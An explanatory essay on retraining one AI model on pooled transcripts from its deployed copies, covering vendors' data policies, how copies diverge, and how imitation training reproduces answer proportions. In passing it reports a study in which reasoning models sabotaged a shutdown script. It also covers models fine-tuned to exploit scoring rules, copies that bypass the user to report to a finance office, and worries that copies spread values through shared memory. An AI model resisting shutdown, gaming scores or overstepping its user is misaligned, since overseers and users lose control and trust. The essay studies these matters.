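# Retraining one AI model on transcripts from its many deployed copies

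## Copies, transcripts and the ways a model is updated

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google runs the same weights in a huge number of conversations at once. Each running instance, or copy, has the same weights as the others but its own conversation, instructions and sometimes stored notes about the user.

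A transcript is the record of what one copy of a model read, wrote and did in one deployment, with any reaction from the user. Developers train later models on some of these transcripts. Pooled retraining means training a single set of weights on text from many copies. It raises questions mainly because copies can behave differently. When two of a model's values conflict, one copy may settle the conflict differently from another. A copy's resolution is the answer it settles on.

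In a hypothetical case, copies of one assistant manage their users' mail, and each finds that an employee has padded an expense claim. Nobody asked the copies to look for fraud. In 60% of cases the copy says nothing unless the user asks (resolution A), in 30% it raises the matter with the user (B), and in 10% it reports the claim to the finance office (C). None of these is plainly a malfunction. A keeps to the assigned task, B leaves the decision with the owner of the mailbox, and C is what an auditor might want, though it bypasses the user. The developer then trains the next version on the transcripts, and the question is what that version's copies will do in the same situation.

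The new model might average the answers in one of two ways. It might produce a compromise, such as a line in a weekly summary noting that a receipt and a claim do not match, or it might keep the disagreement as a mixture, so that its copies still divide roughly 60/30/10. Alternatively, one answer might win outright. This could be A, because it is the most frequent, or a different answer such as B, because users approve of it most.

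The remaining candidate, self-reinforcement, appears only over time. The new model's copies write the next batch of transcripts, so if A has grown from 60% to 65%, the next round of training starts from a pool with more A in it. Growth of a resolution's share from one round to the next is called amplification. Shares can also change by chance. If the developer draws 100 transcripts at random from the 60/30/10 population, the share of A in the sample has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a sample with 55 or 65 cases of A is ordinary. With 10,000 transcripts, the standard deviation is about half a point. This random movement, with no selection for or against any resolution, is called drift. These outcomes can also follow one another. For example, a mixture might be nearly unchanged after one round of training but gone after ten.

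### Why one copy's answer stays with that copy

Training changes a model's weights. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model keeps no copies of the sentences it processes in training, and uses the learned weights to predict new text. Once a leading model is in service, its developer freezes those weights. Telling the model in a chat that it did a good job does not change them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the publication Transformer.

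The context does change during a conversation. It is the text a copy has available as it writes, including instructions, earlier messages and any documents it has opened. Transformer puts the context limit of several current systems at one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and equates two million tokens with about 25 novels. Products that appear to remember a user from one chat to the next store text in a separate database, and the software puts it back into the context.

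When one copy reports the padded claim to the finance office, the other copies don't change. A later copy working for the same user might read a stored note about the episode, but a copy working for somebody else would have no note to read. The resolution reaches other copies only if somebody stores it where they will read it or the developer trains it into the weights.

Developers have good reasons to freeze a deployed model's weights. If every user reaction altered them, according to Transformer, bad actors could easily teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it lose its original training. Training a neural network on new material overwrites what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer who trained on transcripts alone would therefore risk damaging the model's other abilities. Developers work around this by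 blending new material with old, or by training a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The usual mix also contains anchor data, meaning data that does not depend on the deployed model, such as fresh human writing or examples written to the developer's specification.

### One generation

A generation is one round of deploying a model, collecting transcripts and retraining. Suppose the developer deploys the mail assistant and 10,000 copies each come across a padded claim. Given the shares above, 6,000 stay silent, 3,000 tell the user and 1,000 write to the finance office.

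The developer then *records* what happened, though seldom all of it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the data the company may use includes the entire conversation and the user's style settings, but not raw content from connectors (links to outside services such as Google Drive) unless someone copies it into the chat. In the mail case, if a copy reads the mail through a connector, the transcript may hold its decision without the messages that prompted it, and a model would be trained on a report to the finance office with the evidence missing. Google collects more, including information from connected apps and the model's thinking steps, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

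Next the developer *selects* transcripts for training. If a fifth of users permit training, and their permission is unrelated to what their copies did, the pool holds 1,200 cases of A, 600 of B and 200 of C, and the shares stay the same. Feedback buttons work differently, because a user who hears nothing about the claim has little to react to. If 1% of users press a button after A, and 5% after B or C, the pool holds 60 cases of A, 150 of B and 50 of C. The shares are then 23%, 58% and 19%, so B has replaced A as the majority before any training takes place.

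People may also rewrite what they select. Google's human reviewers check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful responses and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A silent copy's transcript can therefore enter training with a reviewer's version of B in place of A. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes a different process, in which the company separates chats from the user's identity and filters or obscures sensitive data.

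After that, the developer trains the model on the selected material, tests the result and redeploys it. The new weights replace the old ones in every copy that runs the new version.

### Three ways to train on a transcript

Imitation training, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the text in the transcripts. For each token in a transcript, the procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and it adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. Training on a transcript that ends in B makes B more probable in that situation and, because probabilities sum to one, makes A and C less probable. The procedure does not assess whether B was a good choice, so any such judgement has to be made when the transcripts are selected.

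In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the usual statistical model, each response has a score *r*, and a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer can train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict the scores, or adjust the language model directly to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. How often the copies give a response affects this training only by affecting which pairs the judges see. If copies choose response A twice as often as response B, a single comparison that ranks B above A does not record that difference.

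Reward training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several new responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and the update makes the responses with higher scores more probable. The scorer may be a reward model or a mechanical check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The responses come from the model in training, not from its deployed copies, so deployment may contribute only the prompt. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family puts instruction data, human-preference data and reinforcement learning data in the last stage of training, so that stage includes all three methods.

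It also matters which model each generation starts from. A developer can restart every generation from the same fixed model or continue from the previous generation's model, in which case the updates accumulate. The distinction is less clear in practice. Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a fine-tune of an earlier model and that later members of the family, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, build on it. That looks like restarting from a common base, although Google's wording is also consistent with a chain in which one later model builds on another.

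OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior one. OpenAI also discloses that it generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that it may have used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Even with new weights, the model can pick up an older model's habits from either kind of text.

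### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collect

All three companies train on some conversations from personal accounts, and all three leave business accounts out by default.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Google (Gemini Apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Training unless the user switches it off | Training unless the user opts out | Training while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
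| Exclusions | Incognito chats, raw connector content | Temporary chats | Temporary chats; chats with "Keep activity" off, unless the user sends feedback |
| Effect of sending feedback | Whole conversation available for training, storage up to 5 years | Whole conversation available for training, even after an opt-out | With "Keep activity" off, the last 24 hours of chats go along with the feedback; storage up to 3 years |
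| Retention | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | No period given in the training policy | 18 months by default, up to 3 years after human review, 72 hours with "Keep activity" off |
| Business accounts | No training | No training by default; customers can opt in | No training outside the customer's domain without permission |

Anthropic's position is the one that has moved. Until 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if the user had switched the option on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the reversal for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic at first set the change for September 28, 2025 and then put it back to October 8. It still describes the arrangement as users choosing to allow the use of their chats, which is accurate for somebody who read the pop-up and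 made a decision, and generous for everybody else. The five-year and 30-day periods appear in BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party guide whose compilers also list the business, education, government and API plans that Anthropic excludes. (An API is the interface through which other companies build a model into their own products.)

OpenAI has data sharing on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*). If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-down, the entire conversation can still be used for training (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*). OpenAI excludes its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default and lets API customers choose to share their inputs and outputs. For personal accounts, Google has a setting that, while on, lets it use saved activity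 to improve its services, "including training generative AI models", though not audio or live video unless the user agrees. For workplace customers, Google rules out human review and training outside the customer's own domain without permission.

MPG ONE's *Does Anthropic train on your data?* reports that opting out keeps a user's chats out of future training, but does not remove them from a training run that has already started or a model that has already been released. After a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations that it flags for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team uses.

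These rules determine which copies' transcripts can be used to train the next model. A padded expense claim is most likely to be in a work mailbox, and work mailboxes mostly belong to business accounts. Some business customers leave no transcripts, because in *Made with Fable 5.1* Anthropic offers eligible customers zero data retention. Cases from the mail example would reach training mainly through people who work on personal plans, through feedback, and through the developer's own staff, since Anthropic says it may include data from employees' use of internal model versions. There is no reason to expect the 60/30/10 split to hold among those cases.

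### Anthropic's statement of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had trained on those findings. Anthropic said that "Claude was also not trained on any user transcripts" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

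As a claim about Claude in general, this conflicts with Anthropic's own documents. On the form for Claude Opus 5, dated July 23, 2026, Anthropic answered yes to whether it used data from user interactions to train the model. It specified chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or otherwise allow the use. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists "user data" without qualification in the training mix of Claude Opus 5.5, which was released the same month as the statement. It lists feedback and permitted user data for Claude Haiku 5.5, and says the mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 documentation for Claude 4, in which Anthropic already named data from users who had opted in.

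The statement may be true if read more narrowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the training sources for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model from mid-2026, and the list includes no user data. If the biology team used that model and the list is complete, the statement holds for the work in dispute. But Anthropic named no model in the words The Irish Times quoted. Mestre himself does not rely on the training theory. He told CNN, in a report carried as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had guided the search. The episode is weak evidence that his data entered a model, and somewhat better evidence that a company's one-sentence denial is a poor guide to what it trains on.

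### How much remains undisclosed

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*), which is why summaries exist for Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries that the lab found and 46 models for which it found none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On a scale from A+ to F, the lab gave Opus 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C.

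In their summaries, the three companies leave out the details that matter most for pooled retraining. None discloses how many user conversations went into a model or what fraction of the training they made up. They also don't explain whether they trained the model to imitate those conversations, drew comparisons from them or only reused the prompts, or what they do when transcripts of similar situations contain opposite decisions.

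Training on deployment data can therefore be called routine in late 2026, but only in a loose sense. OpenAI tells its users that ChatGPT improves through further training on their conversations unless they opt out. In its form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered yes on interactions with its other products but no on interactions with that model, as one would expect if the conversations came from copies of earlier models. The gap between collection and release can be short. Some of the data for GPT-6 Astra dates from as late as August 6, 2026, and the model went on sale in the EU four weeks later, on September 3. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so a generation can last about two months if each release counts as one.

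Continuous updating means changing a model's weights while it is in service, as its users react. The coding tool Cursor has come closest to this, with frequent updates based on its users' behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not describe doing this for their main assistants, although Google reserves the right to update its models periodically after their cut-off date.

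## How far copies of one model disagree

The 60/30/10 split in the mail example is hypothetical. How widely real copies divide depends on how alike their circumstances are. Copies of a leading model nearly always take the same position when asked the same short, clear question in a fresh conversation. Their answers vary more when they have different tasks, users and stored notes, but how much more after months of use is still unknown.

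### Where the differences come from

Copies with identical contexts can still differ, because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If the model has a 30% chance of telling the user about the padded claim in a given context, about 30% of the copies with that context will do so.

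Giving copies of a model different tasks can change how often they choose each answer, beyond the variation from random sampling. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), models chose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better vibes or is more democratic. They answered either the bare question or the same question while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, changing the task shifted the choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about 5%, roughly what a test at the usual 5% threshold would produce if temperature had no effect.

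Some differences between copies are deliberate, because a business that builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that every copy in the product reads first. An accounting firm, for example, might tell its assistant to report all irregularities. Prompts that only favour one value over another have had less predictable effects. In *DailyDilemmas* (2024), system prompts mostly failed to steer GPT-4 Turbo between conflicting values, and some strengthened the same value whether they were written to favour it or the opposing one. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

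Users can also change a copy's position by arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate another model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when its opponent used the most effective persuasion technique. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 29.3%. When the models had to act on their position by choosing a tool, both changed their choice in about 40% of cases after a debate. Stated positions changed in the early rounds, while changes in action kept growing as the conversation went on. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the experimenters favoured questions on which models already disagree and used an opponent that was trying to win.

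Long conversations can also change a model's behaviour when it has no opponent. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed a value strongly in the first turn and more mildly later, even when the assistant was not steered. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked an internal measure of how close three open models stayed to their default assistant character. The models stayed close to it during coding and other bounded tasks, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own nature.

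*ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift across 23 models in long coding sessions too, which seems to contradict the finding on coding. But the drift is mainly in tone and in how models describe themselves, and the tested models did not produce the sessions. A reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the intended manner, while condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably do so. A copy that sorts mail all day would probably drift less than one that talks with a user in distress.

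Stored notes have a more direct effect on decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes about a user's private life and then set them unrelated professional tasks. A note that the user skims novels, for example, might lead a model to run a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a product catalogue. With such notes, the models moved 38 to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12% with neutral notes. These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues had refined the scenarios to maximize the effect. When they swapped in notes written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. In the mail example, a note that the user is relaxed about rules could make that user's copy more likely to stay silent.

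### When a copy ranks its own values

A copy might also reason its way to a position of its own. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main human example is utilitarianism. People who start from ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about welfare, and then explain honesty or fairness as ways of promoting it. This involves a tradeoff between simplicity and preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. A simpler value gives clear answers where the old values conflicted, but it may overrule some of those values.

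One mail copy might conclude that discretion and honesty are both forms of loyalty to the mailbox's owner, and always choose B. Another might conclude that both serve the company's finances, and choose C. Each would then apply its rule to cases unrelated to expenses. Ngo, who mostly has training in mind, suggests that it could write a model's thoughts about such trade-offs into its weights. Retraining on transcripts that contain the copies' reasoning would be one way to do this.

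Until recently, a copy's reflections disappeared when the chat ended. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on models that keep learning after release, argues that memory changes this. A copy that notices a conflict between being helpful and being honest can decide which matters more, save that conclusion and apply it in later chats. If copies share a memory store, the conclusion can also reach other copies, and some researchers worry that copies might spread their values on purpose. The essay also points out that developers may invite such reflection. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium" about its core values.

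The essay acknowledges that several researchers don't expect models to reflect on their goals in this way. An agent can plan how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train models not to question their instructions. The essay replies that planning will probably sometimes involve asking whether to pursue a subgoal, so even an agent built purely for capability is likely to question some goals. It concedes that this questioning might not extend to the agent's highest-level motives.

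One commenter on Ngo's post asks why an agent that values three things would replace them with a fourth. The commenter says that people with conflicting principles hesitate and then pick one, rather than freezing. Another suggests that a mind could simply store an exception, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". Ngo answers that unsystematized values leave many conflicts without a defined answer, and that capable minds will tend to correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. He agrees that the idea is very speculative.

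When transcripts from many copies are pooled for retraining, an exception that one copy has stored matters as much as a broad theory. A copy that records "stayed silent last time" and follows that precedent becomes more consistent with itself, but not with the other copies.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Two copies can give opposite answers without holding different values. They may read ambiguous instructions differently, or the model may have no preference and pick more or less at random. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example of each. In the example of ambiguity, Schlatter and colleagues had found that reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then showed that most of the resistance disappears once the prompt makes clear that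 shutdown takes priority. In the example of possible indifference, models choosing which country's citizens to save seemed to favour some nations, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The mail case is ambiguous because an instruction to manage somebody's mail leaves open what to do about fraud. One more sentence in the system prompt might remove the split. But the pool of transcripts looks the same whatever caused the split. A copy that misread its instructions, one that picked at random and one that deliberated carefully can all choose A, and imitation training raises the probability of A in each case.

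### The 175-question test

Graham and colleagues wanted to measure contradictions that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain. They put together 175 short questions, each with one natural reading and either high stakes or a clear answer. One asks whether it is fine to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail the wallet back, and another asks whether the user may drive home after four beers. Others are about AI safety, the model's situation and goals, or a user's delusions. The researchers asked a model each question 20 times and let it reason before answering. The model could also decline to answer or call the question unclear, and refusing all 20 times counted as one position.

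A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the 20 answers side by side and sorted them into groups. Two answers are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. If group *k* holds a fraction *p*ₖ of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

in units called nats. Entropy is zero when all the answers fall into one group and ln 20, about 3.0, when all 20 are incompatible. Raising *e* to the power H gives an effective number of positions, so an even split between two positions counts as exactly two.

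| | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 answers compatible | 0 | 1 |
| 19 answers against 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Frontier models, average over 175 questions | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Model fine-tuned on insecure code, average | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Mail example, 60/30/10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |

The frontier group consisted of 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, with none from the GPT-6 generation. They averaged 0.06 nats, and each held a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions, so on most of the remaining questions their answers must have varied only slightly. For example, a model that gave one dissenting answer in 20 on 30% of the questions, and none on the rest, would average 0.06. The 60/30/10 split in the mail example gives 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats, 15 times the frontier average, so it would be very unusual for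 a frontier model to split that way on one of the 175 questions.

The result depends on the judge, Opus 4.8, which also sorted its own answers because it was one of the 16 models tested. Graham and colleagues ran it three times with the answers in different orders, and its verdicts on whether a set held one position or several matched 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, gave the same verdicts as Opus 4.8 equally often. Opus 4.8 also made no mistakes when sorting 87 artificial sets for which the experimenters knew the right grouping.

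The choice of questions is a weaker point. Graham and colleagues concede that their idea of a clear-cut answer overlaps with what companies train models to say, which could make the frontier models look better than they are. They do not treat a low score as proof that a model is coherent.

### What narrow fine-tuning did

The same test gave very different results for narrow fine-tunes of GPT-4.1, which are models trained further on a single kind of example. The examples included code with undisclosed security holes, answers that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task, and economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Researchers had built several of these models to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave broadly. The fine-tunes added between 0.10 and 0.85 nats of entropy. When asked 20 times who it was, the insecure-code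 model gave five incompatible identities, while GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

Part of this incoherence may come from fine-tuning damaging the models' general abilities. The two most incoherent models also did worse on a test of school mathematics, where the insecure-code model lost 16 percentage points and the scoring-rule model lost 20. But most of the other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without any measurable loss of ability.

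Graham and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers lowered the entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, which still left the models well above the frontier group. Rewriting the economics answers in the tone of an assistant made no clear difference. Mixing the economics data in equal parts with harmless examples brought the models back to the baseline. But they ran only a few trials and did not try the mixture on the insecure-code or scoring-rule data, where the damage was greatest.

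Retraining on pooled transcripts is also further training on selected text. A broad pool of ordinary conversations is more like the mixed data than the narrow data, which is mildly reassuring, though the evidence is thin. If a developer used only the expense-claim transcripts, to settle that one behaviour, the training data would be closer to the narrow case.

### Disagreement within a context and between contexts

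Because the 175-question test keeps the context fixed, it captures only part of the disagreement in a pool of transcripts. In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 questions, nearly all of them factual, in three framings each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They split the total entropy in two:

H(G) = H(G | V) + I(G; V)

G is the group an answer falls into and V is the framing. H(G | V) is the average entropy within a framing, and I(G; V) is the extra entropy from pooling the framings. The frontier models' total entropy stayed below 0.08 nats. For the fine-tunes, most of the variation occurred within a single framing.

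To apply the formula to the mail assistant, suppose half the copies work for sole traders and split 90/10/0, while the other half work for firms with a written fraud policy and split 30/50/20. The pooled split is still 60/30/10, with an entropy of 0.90 nats. The average entropy within each kind of customer is 0.68 nats, and the difference between the two kinds accounts for the remaining 0.22. The pooled split could also be 60/30/10 if each customer's copies agreed completely among themselves, in which case all 0.90 nats would come from differences between customers.

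### Studies that find more variation

Adding a tip or a threat to a factual question changes the context only mildly. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or stopping an AI's shutdown, across the same five tasks as before. The rankings were broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other varied by a factor of 2.47. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

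These choices had no neutral option, so indifference may explain some of the movement. A model with no preference still has to choose, and the style of a Reddit post could be enough to change its answer. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. Either way, the different choices would end up in the transcripts.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the options instead of the task. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, models met this standard across all seven versions for only 59.5% of the statements. The share ranged from 10% for a base model, which has had no assistant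 training, to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

The test is strict, because one lost trial out of 20 can fail a whole sequence, and most sequences did trend in the expected direction. But the reversals make it harder to infer a stable ranking of values from a model's choices. A mail assistant with the same fault might report a small false claim but not a larger one. Reasoning helped more than size did, raising GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25% to 58%, while the full-size GPT-5.4 scored 41% without reasoning.

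It is unclear how much such choices reveal about a model's behavior. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes that a model's priorities depend on how researchers elicit them, and differ between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preferences for seven models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told the models that good work on tasks such as essays and translations would bring about an outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. Surveys of stated preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to the behavior that transcripts record.

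These results are consistent with the low entropy of the frontier models. Graham and colleagues chose questions with clear answers and repeated them in one context, while the studies that found more variation used contested choices and changed the task or the options. The padded expense claim is also contested, and the copies that meet it have different instructions and users. Their answers could be split much more widely than 1.06 positions, but no experiment has measured this.

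### Copies with months of memory

All 20 answers in the main test started from the same short question, so the test could not detect anything a copy learns over months with one user. Asking the same question of copies with such memories would be a different experiment, because each copy would have its own context.

It is hard to test before release how far copies will disagree. The continual-learning essay, drawing on an argument by Alex Mallen, says that a developer could build an artificial memory as large as a real one but would struggle to reproduce a real memory's chains of cause and effect, in which a note leads to a decision, the user reacts, and the reaction shapes the next note. The developer could instead test copies at intervals during deployment, but this costs more and detects changes only after they happen.

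Twenty samples are also likely to miss rare answers. If 1% of copies would do something drastic about the padded claim, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 samples would show it. Ten thousand deployed copies would produce about 100 such transcripts.

Memory would also make a large pool less informative than it looks. Suppose 100 copies each decide once what to do about padded claims, save the decision and follow it in 100 later cases. The developer then has 10,000 transcripts but only 100 independent decisions, so the standard deviation in the share of A would be about 5 percentage points instead of half a point.

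## What imitation training does with transcripts that disagree

If 60% of the transcripts give one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third, imitation training pushes the model towards giving each answer at those same rates, rather than blending the three or always choosing the most common. These rates are easy to shift by accident because they depend on how the developer weights the transcripts, which parts of the context the transcripts keep, and the temperature at which the finished model runs.

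### Why the proportions carry over

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the training target for each token as a distribution that gives probability 1 to the token in the transcript and 0 to every other token. Each transcript therefore trains the model towards doing what that copy did with probability 1. The model learns a mixture of behaviours only because the transcripts disagree.

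Suppose that in some context a fraction *q*ᵢ of the transcripts contain answer *i*, and the model gives that answer probability *p*ᵢ. The average penalty, or cross-entropy, is

L(p) = −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the transcripts, which is 0.90 nats for a 60/30/10 split, and training cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the data and is zero only when the two are identical. An ideal learner, one with enough data and capacity to reach the minimum, therefore reproduces the 60/30/10 split.

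Any other answer pattern has a higher average penalty. A model that puts 98% on A and 1% each on B and C has an average penalty of 1.85 nats, and one that splits evenly has 1.10. A model that puts half its probability on a compromise, such as the line in a weekly summary, and divides the rest 60/30/10 has 1.59. No transcript contains the compromise, so putting probability on it only leaves less for the answers that do appear.

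The size of each update keeps the majority answer's probability from rising to 100%. The model computes its probabilities from internal scores called logits. A transcript with answer A raises A's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is A's current probability, and a transcript with any other answer lowers it in proportion to *p*. If *p* is 90%, the 6,000 A transcripts raise A's logit with a total strength of 600, while the 4,000 others lower it with a total strength of 3,600. The two effects balance when *p* is exactly 60%.

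If the deployed copies already split 60/30/10 and the developer continues training from the same model, an unbiased sample of their transcripts will not change that split on average. The new model's split then changes only through drift or through something in the pipeline that biases the sample.

A real answer is many tokens long, but the same argument applies to each token. The model learns the 60/30/10 split at the point where the three answers begin to differ. Every later token depends on what the model has already written. Once a copy has addressed a message to the finance office, only C transcripts match that beginning, so the copy continues with C.

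### How closely real models follow the proportions

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, tested something close to this on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. They wrote responses to multiple-choice questions for two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each question was labeled A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. Each response opened with a name. They made 1,500 transcripts from 375 questions, half for each character.

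After fine-tuning, the model opened as Alice and as Bob about half the time each. When the researchers supplied the opening "I am Alice", the model went on to answer or refuse as Alice would. In another test, with three characters in the proportions 80/15/5, it chose the main one 78% of the time. The model reproduced the disagreement by choosing between whole characters and showed no sign of blending them. The conditions were very clean, since each character followed a fixed rule and identified itself in the first few words.

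Ordinary fine-tuning data is messier and often scarcer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, as the amount of data grows, the variety of a model's output approaches that of the population that supplied the data. With too little data, the output can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on small, curated datasets often overfit the dominant patterns and neglect rare ones. Both findings can hold if the amount of data explains the difference. With thousands of padded-claim transcripts, the model should reproduce the share of each resolution fairly well. With 50 hand-picked ones, only about five would show resolution C, and the model could easily stop producing it.

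Developers can also teach proportions deliberately. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes two methods for teaching a model to draw numbers from a stated distribution. One trains the model on sampled numbers, as ordinary imitation training would, and the other gives it the full set of target probabilities at each token. A developer could use either method to keep the mail assistant's 60/30/10 split, but would have to change the pool of transcripts to get a single answer.

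According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), imitation training with cross-entropy loss should make a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, and not just its wording, match how often that answer is right. This should hold when the model can tell from the question which answers it is likely to give. The theory gives no reason to expect such a match after preference or reward training, though it doesn't rule one out. Developers commonly apply both to an assistant after imitation training, so the released model may not keep the mixture of answers it learned by imitation.

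A theoretical result points the other way. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analysed recommender systems built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They found that attention, which weighs earlier parts of the input, can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in what the system recommends. The input to these systems is a list of a user's past purchases or views. A mail copy in a fresh conversation has no such list, but a copy with months of stored decisions does, so a habit might grow stronger there than its frequency warrants.

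### What counts as one example

Everything so far assumes that each transcript counts once. Developers can choose to count some transcripts more than others, without meaning to change what the model values.

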